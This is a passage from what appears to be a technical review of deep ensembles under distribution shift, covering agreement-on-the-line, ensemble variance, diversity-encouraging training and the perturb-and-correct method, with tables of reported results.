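On the strongest ImageNet-C corruptions, some single networks deviate from the linear trend between performance on familiar and shifted data, and so do the ensembles. Randomly drawing members from a group of similar networks would not find unusually robust ones on such data. Zaidi and colleagues found them by using corrupted validation images to select networks with varied architectures. Selecting networks with varied hyperparameters in the same way gave smaller gains.

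### Members pretrained on other data

The heterogeneous ensembles in the ImageNet result varied the architecture and training recipe but not the source of the images, so the result does not cover members with different pretraining data. Abe and colleagues took their 78 ImageNet networks from the "standard" group in Taori and colleagues' collection. Networks in that group were trained on the ordinary ImageNet training set without special robustness techniques, and networks trained on more data are in a separate group.

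For image classifiers, the source of diversity matters. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) cites earlier findings that classifiers built on CLIP and on other backbones follow different lines relating in-distribution accuracy to accuracy on shifted data, so two of them with equal in-distribution accuracy can differ under shift. An ensemble with a member above the standard line can also be above it, as when Kumar and colleagues averaged a standard model with a robust one, though part of the advantage comes from that member rather than from averaging.

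Language models behaved differently in the 2024 paper. It fine-tuned models from several families, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, on question answering and natural language inference, and tested them on text from other sources. Although their pretraining text differed, all the models fell on the same line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on shifted data. The paper suggests that their pretraining datasets were more alike than those of vision models. Varied pretraining may therefore provide effective robustness only if the pretraining data really differ.

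### Variance at a given level of member uncertainty

The variance among ensemble members' predictions is usually higher on shifted images than on in-distribution ones. A common explanation is that the training data don't constrain the members' predictions on shifted images, so disagreement shows that an image is unfamiliar. If so, the variance should be higher on shifted images than on in-distribution images about which the individual members are equally unsure.

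Abe and colleagues tested this with ten CIFAR-10 ensembles and three ImageNet ensembles, each made of one architecture trained with five random seeds. They measured each member's uncertainty as $U$, one minus the sum of its squared class probabilities.

They estimated the average variance at each level of member uncertainty for both in-distribution and shifted images, and compared the two curves. For a WideResNet ensemble on CINIC-10 and an AlexNet ensemble on ImageNetV2, the curves differed by about 1%. For most other pairs of ensemble and test set, the difference was a few per cent or not statistically significant. The result was the same when they measured diversity by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A few cases showed a sizeable increase, such as DenseNet-169 on the strongest Gaussian noise, but these followed no consistent pattern across architectures and datasets.

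Variance therefore rises on shifted data because the members are unsure about more of the images. If the members are equally unsure about an ambiguous in-distribution photograph and an unfamiliar one, their variance is about the same on both.

Many researchers interpret the variance across an ensemble's members as epistemic uncertainty, which more training data would reduce, and the members' average uncertainty as aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the image. If this were right, shifted images should have more variance than familiar images with the same average member uncertainty. Abe and colleagues illustrate this pattern with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty has an exact formula. They fitted it to 25 points between 0 and 5. Between −5 and 0, where it had no data, its variance was much higher than at fitted points with the same noise level.

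They advise caution in using ensemble variance to decide, for example, which new images to label. An ensemble's total uncertainty still rises under shift, so it can help flag doubtful predictions. The experiment included no heterogeneous ensembles, so it did not test whether members with different backbones show extra variance on unfamiliar images.

### Agreement between models under shift

How often two networks agree on shifted images can usually be predicted from how often they agree on in-distribution images. Baek and colleagues measured agreement, the share of images on which two networks predict the same class, for hundreds of networks on more than 20 shifts. On every shift where accuracy on shifted images was linearly related to in-distribution accuracy, agreement was too, and the two lines were nearly the same. The pattern held for pairs with different architectures. The last column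 of the table shows the average error of the accuracies predicted from agreement.

| Shifted test set | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | $R^2$, accuracy | $R^2$, agreement | Error of predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.857 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.1 points |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 3.9 points |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946 | 0.972 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.1 points |
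| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.834 | 0.870 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 1.5 points |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.3 points |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.5 points |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.700 | 0.411 | 0.738 | 0.424 | 5.0 points |

Measuring agreement requires no labels, so the agreement line can be used in place of the accuracy line. The method measures how often each pair of networks agrees on in-distribution and on shifted images, fits a line to those rates, and applies it to each network's in-distribution accuracy to estimate its accuracy on shifted images. The errors in the table come from a refined version that also uses each network's own agreement with the others on the shifted images and needs at least three networks.

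This also helps to explain why ensembles stay on the line. Suppose two networks are each 76% accurate on ImageNet and agree on 80% of images, so their normalised disagreement is 20/24, or 0.83. The fitted lines for ImageNetV2 predict 64.0% accuracy and 70.7% agreement, which gives a normalised disagreement of 29.3/36.0, or 0.81. Because disagreement grows roughly in proportion to errors, averaging should remove about the same share of errors on both datasets.

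The pattern did not hold for tissue slides from a new hospital or wildlife camera images from new places, where neither accuracy nor agreement on the shifted data had a clear linear relationship with its in-distribution value. Abe and colleagues tested neither shift. Without that relationship, in-distribution accuracy is of little help in predicting which network will do well on shifted data. The 100 BERT models of McCoy and colleagues are an extreme case, with similar accuracy on familiar text but widely different accuracy on HANS.

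Higher in-distribution accuracy can also go with lower accuracy on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained networks on coloured handwritten digits and on satellite images, with a misleading clue and some wrong labels in the training data. With few wrong labels, networks that were more accurate in-distribution were also more accurate on shifted data, but with many, they were less accurate. On the satellite images, the relation stayed positive if training stopped before the networks had memorised the wrong labels. When the relation is negative, selecting members by in-distribution accuracy would pick the worst candidates for shifted data.

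Nobody has fully explained why the two lines match. Baek and colleagues found that they coincide for neural networks but not for random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers or other model families. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) points out that none of the earlier empirical studies gives conditions under which independently trained models agree.

Later studies mostly support using agreement as a guide. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that the rank correlation between agreement and shifted accuracy across models was 0.979 on RxRx1 (microscope images of cells) and 0.926 on ImageNet-R. The models were badly calibrated on both sets, although the original theory linking agreement to accuracy requires calibration. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) predicts how far different models' internal representations of a given image agree. Predictions fitted on ImageNet still correlated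 with measured agreement on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and noisy ImageNet-C images, though the strength varied between test sets.

### Fine-tuned members that agree too much under shift

Agreement can stay too high when ensemble members come from one pretrained checkpoint. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* compared three ways to vary fine-tuned copies: random starting weights for the final layer, a different order of the training data, and a different random 10% of those data. The image classifiers were linear layers on a frozen CLIP network. The language models (GPT-2 and OPT) were fine-tuned in full for up to 20 epochs at a low learning rate.

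Only random starting weights reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. The table gives the average error in the predicted performance, as a percentage of the true value.

| What differs between the copies | CIFAR-10-C | Questions on Amazon reviews | Questions on Reddit posts | SNLI (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer's starting weights | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
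| Order of the data | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Subset of the data | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

Pairs of models trained on different orders or subsets of the training data agreed nearly as often on shifted data as on in-distribution data, even though accuracy had dropped, so they largely shared their additional errors. For example, if accuracy falls from 80% to 60% while two models still agree on 90% of images, their normalised disagreement (disagreement divided by error rate) falls from 0.50 to 0.25. The maximum share of errors that a vote could correct falls with it.

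The difference probably arises because light training leaves traces of the starting weights in features that the fine-tuning images hardly use. Those traces barely affect in-distribution predictions but can matter on shifted images that do use the features. The choice of starting weights matters less with longer and heavier training, and Baek and colleagues found matching lines for networks trained from scratch. The practical advice for an ensemble built from one checkpoint is to give each member a newly initialised final layer.

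### Which shifts averaging can repair

Agreement statistics do not show why members share errors under some shifts and not under others. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, approach this by splitting the expected squared error on shifted data. For an ensemble of $M$ members that come from the same random training procedure,

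$$\text{expected error} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{covariance}.$$

Much as in the earlier formula for seeds, bias is the error of the average prediction over all training runs, and variance is the spread of individual runs around that average. The new term, covariance, measures how much two members deviate from their averages in the same direction. The training data can also be treated as random, in which case errors that members pick up from a shared training set appear as covariance.

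With a variance of 0.10 and five members, the last two terms add up to 0.02 if the covariance is zero and to 0.06 if it is 0.05. If the members are identical, the covariance equals the variance and their sum stays at 0.10. More diverse members lower the covariance, but adding members does not lower the bias.

Ramé and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift:

- **Covariate shift.** The inputs change but the correct label for a given input does not, as with new lighting or a new camera.
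- **Correlation shift.** The relation between the inputs and the labels changes. In ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, the colour predicts the label during training, and the link is reversed at test time.

They show that the second kind raises the bias. Write $f_S$ for the correct labelling in the training data, $f_T$ for the correct labelling in the shifted data, and $\bar f_S$ for the average prediction over training runs. If the average network fits the training labelling well, then

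$$\text{bias}^2 \approx \int_{\text{seen}} (f_T-f_S)^2\,p_T\,dx + \int_{\text{unseen}} (f_T-\bar f_S)^2\,p_T\,dx,$$

where $p_T$ is the density of the shifted inputs. The first integral covers inputs that could have occurred in training but now have a different label. The second covers inputs that could not have occurred in training, on which the average network may simply guess wrong. A covariate shift can therefore also raise the bias if it moves far enough from the training data.

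Covariate shift mainly raises the variance. In a simplified setting, Ramé and colleagues prove that variance grows with the distance between the training and test inputs. The proof assumes an extremely wide network and training images that are nearly unrelated to one another, so the result is useful for thinking about real networks but isn't guaranteed to hold for them.

Averaging members' predictions reduces squared error only when those predictions differ. Suppose three members give the correct one of two classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on a photograph in strange lighting. Their average squared error is 0.22, and the ensemble's is 0.16. On a digit with a reversed colour, all three rely on the colour and give the correct class 0.1, so their average error and the ensemble's are both 0.81. Ramé and colleagues confirmed on ColoredMNIST that averaging fails when all the members rely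 on the same misleading feature.

Their own method averages the members' weights into one network, so it takes no more compute to run than a single model. The averaged network approximates an ensemble only if the members' weights are close together, which limits how diverse the members can be. They therefore start every run from the same pretrained weights and vary the hyperparameters moderately, along with the augmentation, data order and training length. They report the best results to date on all the real-world datasets in DomainBed, a standard collection of tests on unseen domains. The method cannot combine different architectures or separately pretrained backbones, which are the differences most likely to change the bias.

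### Training members to disagree on unlabelled images

If all members rely on a misleading feature because it is the easiest one to learn, one can train another member to avoid it. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) does this by training members to agree on the labelled training images and disagree on unlabelled images from outside the training distribution. It rewards disagreement only on the unlabelled images, whereas the reward that Abe and colleagues (2023) tested included the training images.

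The first network $h_1$ trains in the ordinary way. The second, $h_2$, minimises its usual training loss plus a weight $\alpha$ times an agreement penalty, summed over the unlabelled images. For two classes the penalty on one image is

$$\mathcal A = -\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two networks' probabilities. The expression in brackets is the probability that two labels, one drawn from each prediction, differ.

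If $h_1$ gives class 1 a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.71 when $h_2$ also gives class 1 a probability of 0.9, 0.69 when $h_2$ gives it 0.5, and 0.20 when $h_2$ gives it 0.1. If $h_1$ gives both classes 0.5, the penalty is 0.69 whatever $h_2$ predicts. The penalty therefore affects $h_2$ only on images where $h_1$ is fairly confident.

Pagliardini and colleagues illustrate the effect with photographs of animals. The first network recognises an African crowned crane by one simple feature that a porcupine in an unlabelled image also has. To disagree about the porcupine, the second network has to use other features of the crane, such as its beak and red throat pouch. The networks train one after the other because training them at the same time proved unstable. With more than two classes, the penalty compares the class $h_1$ predicts with all the other classes combined.

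They justify the method by assuming that some classifier is right on both the training data and the shifted data. Since nobody knows which one, they try to spread the members over the classifiers that fit the training data, so that at least one member is close to it. They report less reliance on shortcuts, better uncertainty estimates and better transfer on several datasets.

Training members to disagree does not ensure that their average is accurate. Where the first network is confidently right about an unlabelled image, the penalty pushes the second towards a wrong answer. The average then ends up near an even split, which is useful as a warning but not as a prediction. Pagliardini and colleagues suggest taking a weighted average of the members or, with some labelled data from the new task, picking the best one. Picking is better if the feature the first network relies on now predicts the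 opposite label, as in the three benchmarks of Kumar and colleagues.

### Perturb-and-correct

Quint's perturb-and-correct method, introduced earlier, needs neither unlabelled images nor further training runs. It makes each member from one trained network in three steps:

1. Add random changes to the weights of one hidden layer. This alters the values that the layer passes on.
2. Run a set of in-distribution images through the altered layer.
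3. Refit the next layer by least squares, so that on those images its outputs before the activation function match the original network's as closely as possible. A penalty keeps the new weights close to the old ones.

All other weights stay the same. On inputs like the calibration images, the refitted layer cancels most of the change. On an input that affects the hidden layer in ways the calibration images did not, part of the change remains and the members' predictions differ. If the effect of the change on a shifted input can be predicted from its effect on the calibration images, the members still agree.

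Most of the image tests measure detection, or how well a score separates familiar images from images of other kinds. Quint trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and used the entropy of the averaged prediction as the score. AUROC is the AUC described earlier, applied here to ranking unfamiliar images above familiar ones. The false-alarm column gives the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images. The near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far sets include handwritten digits and textures. SCOD, the third method in the table, estimates the uncertainty of a single trained network.

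| | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Near AUROC | Near, wrongly accepted | Far AUROC | Far, wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOD | 95.7% | 89.7% | 39.4% | 92.6% | 21.4% |
| Deep ensemble of five | 96.6% | 91.1% | 40.4% | 94.6% | 19.5% |
| Perturb-and-correct | 95.6% | 91.6% | 33.1% | 95.1% | 18.2% |

Perturb-and-correct detected unfamiliar images slightly better than the deep ensemble, but its accuracy was about a point lower and no better than a single network's. Its members start from one network and stay close to it on familiar data, so averaging them corrects few of that network's errors. The detection score combines each member's uncertainty with the disagreement among members, so these figures don't show how much the disagreement contributed.

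On ImageNet, the method made 20 members by altering the last block of a pretrained vision transformer. Accuracy fell from 81.1% to 80.8%, while NLL improved from 0.848 to 0.805 and ECE from 9.1% to 5.4%. Near-OOD AUROC was 76.5% with the refitting step and 72.5% with the same random changes but no refitting. A simple detector based on an image's distance from the training data in feature space scored 78.8%.

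The test closest to prediction under shift uses MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Networks were trained on expert behaviour to predict how a simulated robot moves, then tested on robots that acted at random. Perturb-and-correct had the best NLL of six methods in 8 of 11 environments, and its average rank across all 11 was 1.55, against 3.00 for deep ensembles. The difference between the two was statistically significant for detecting the random behaviour but not for NLL. In a separate run on the Humanoid environment, the detection AUROC was 0.34, which is worse than guessing.

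Training the CIFAR-10 network took about 8,000 seconds, and making the members added at most about 100 seconds. Quint estimates that 50 independently trained networks would take about 400,000 seconds. The two ensembles take about the same time to run per image.
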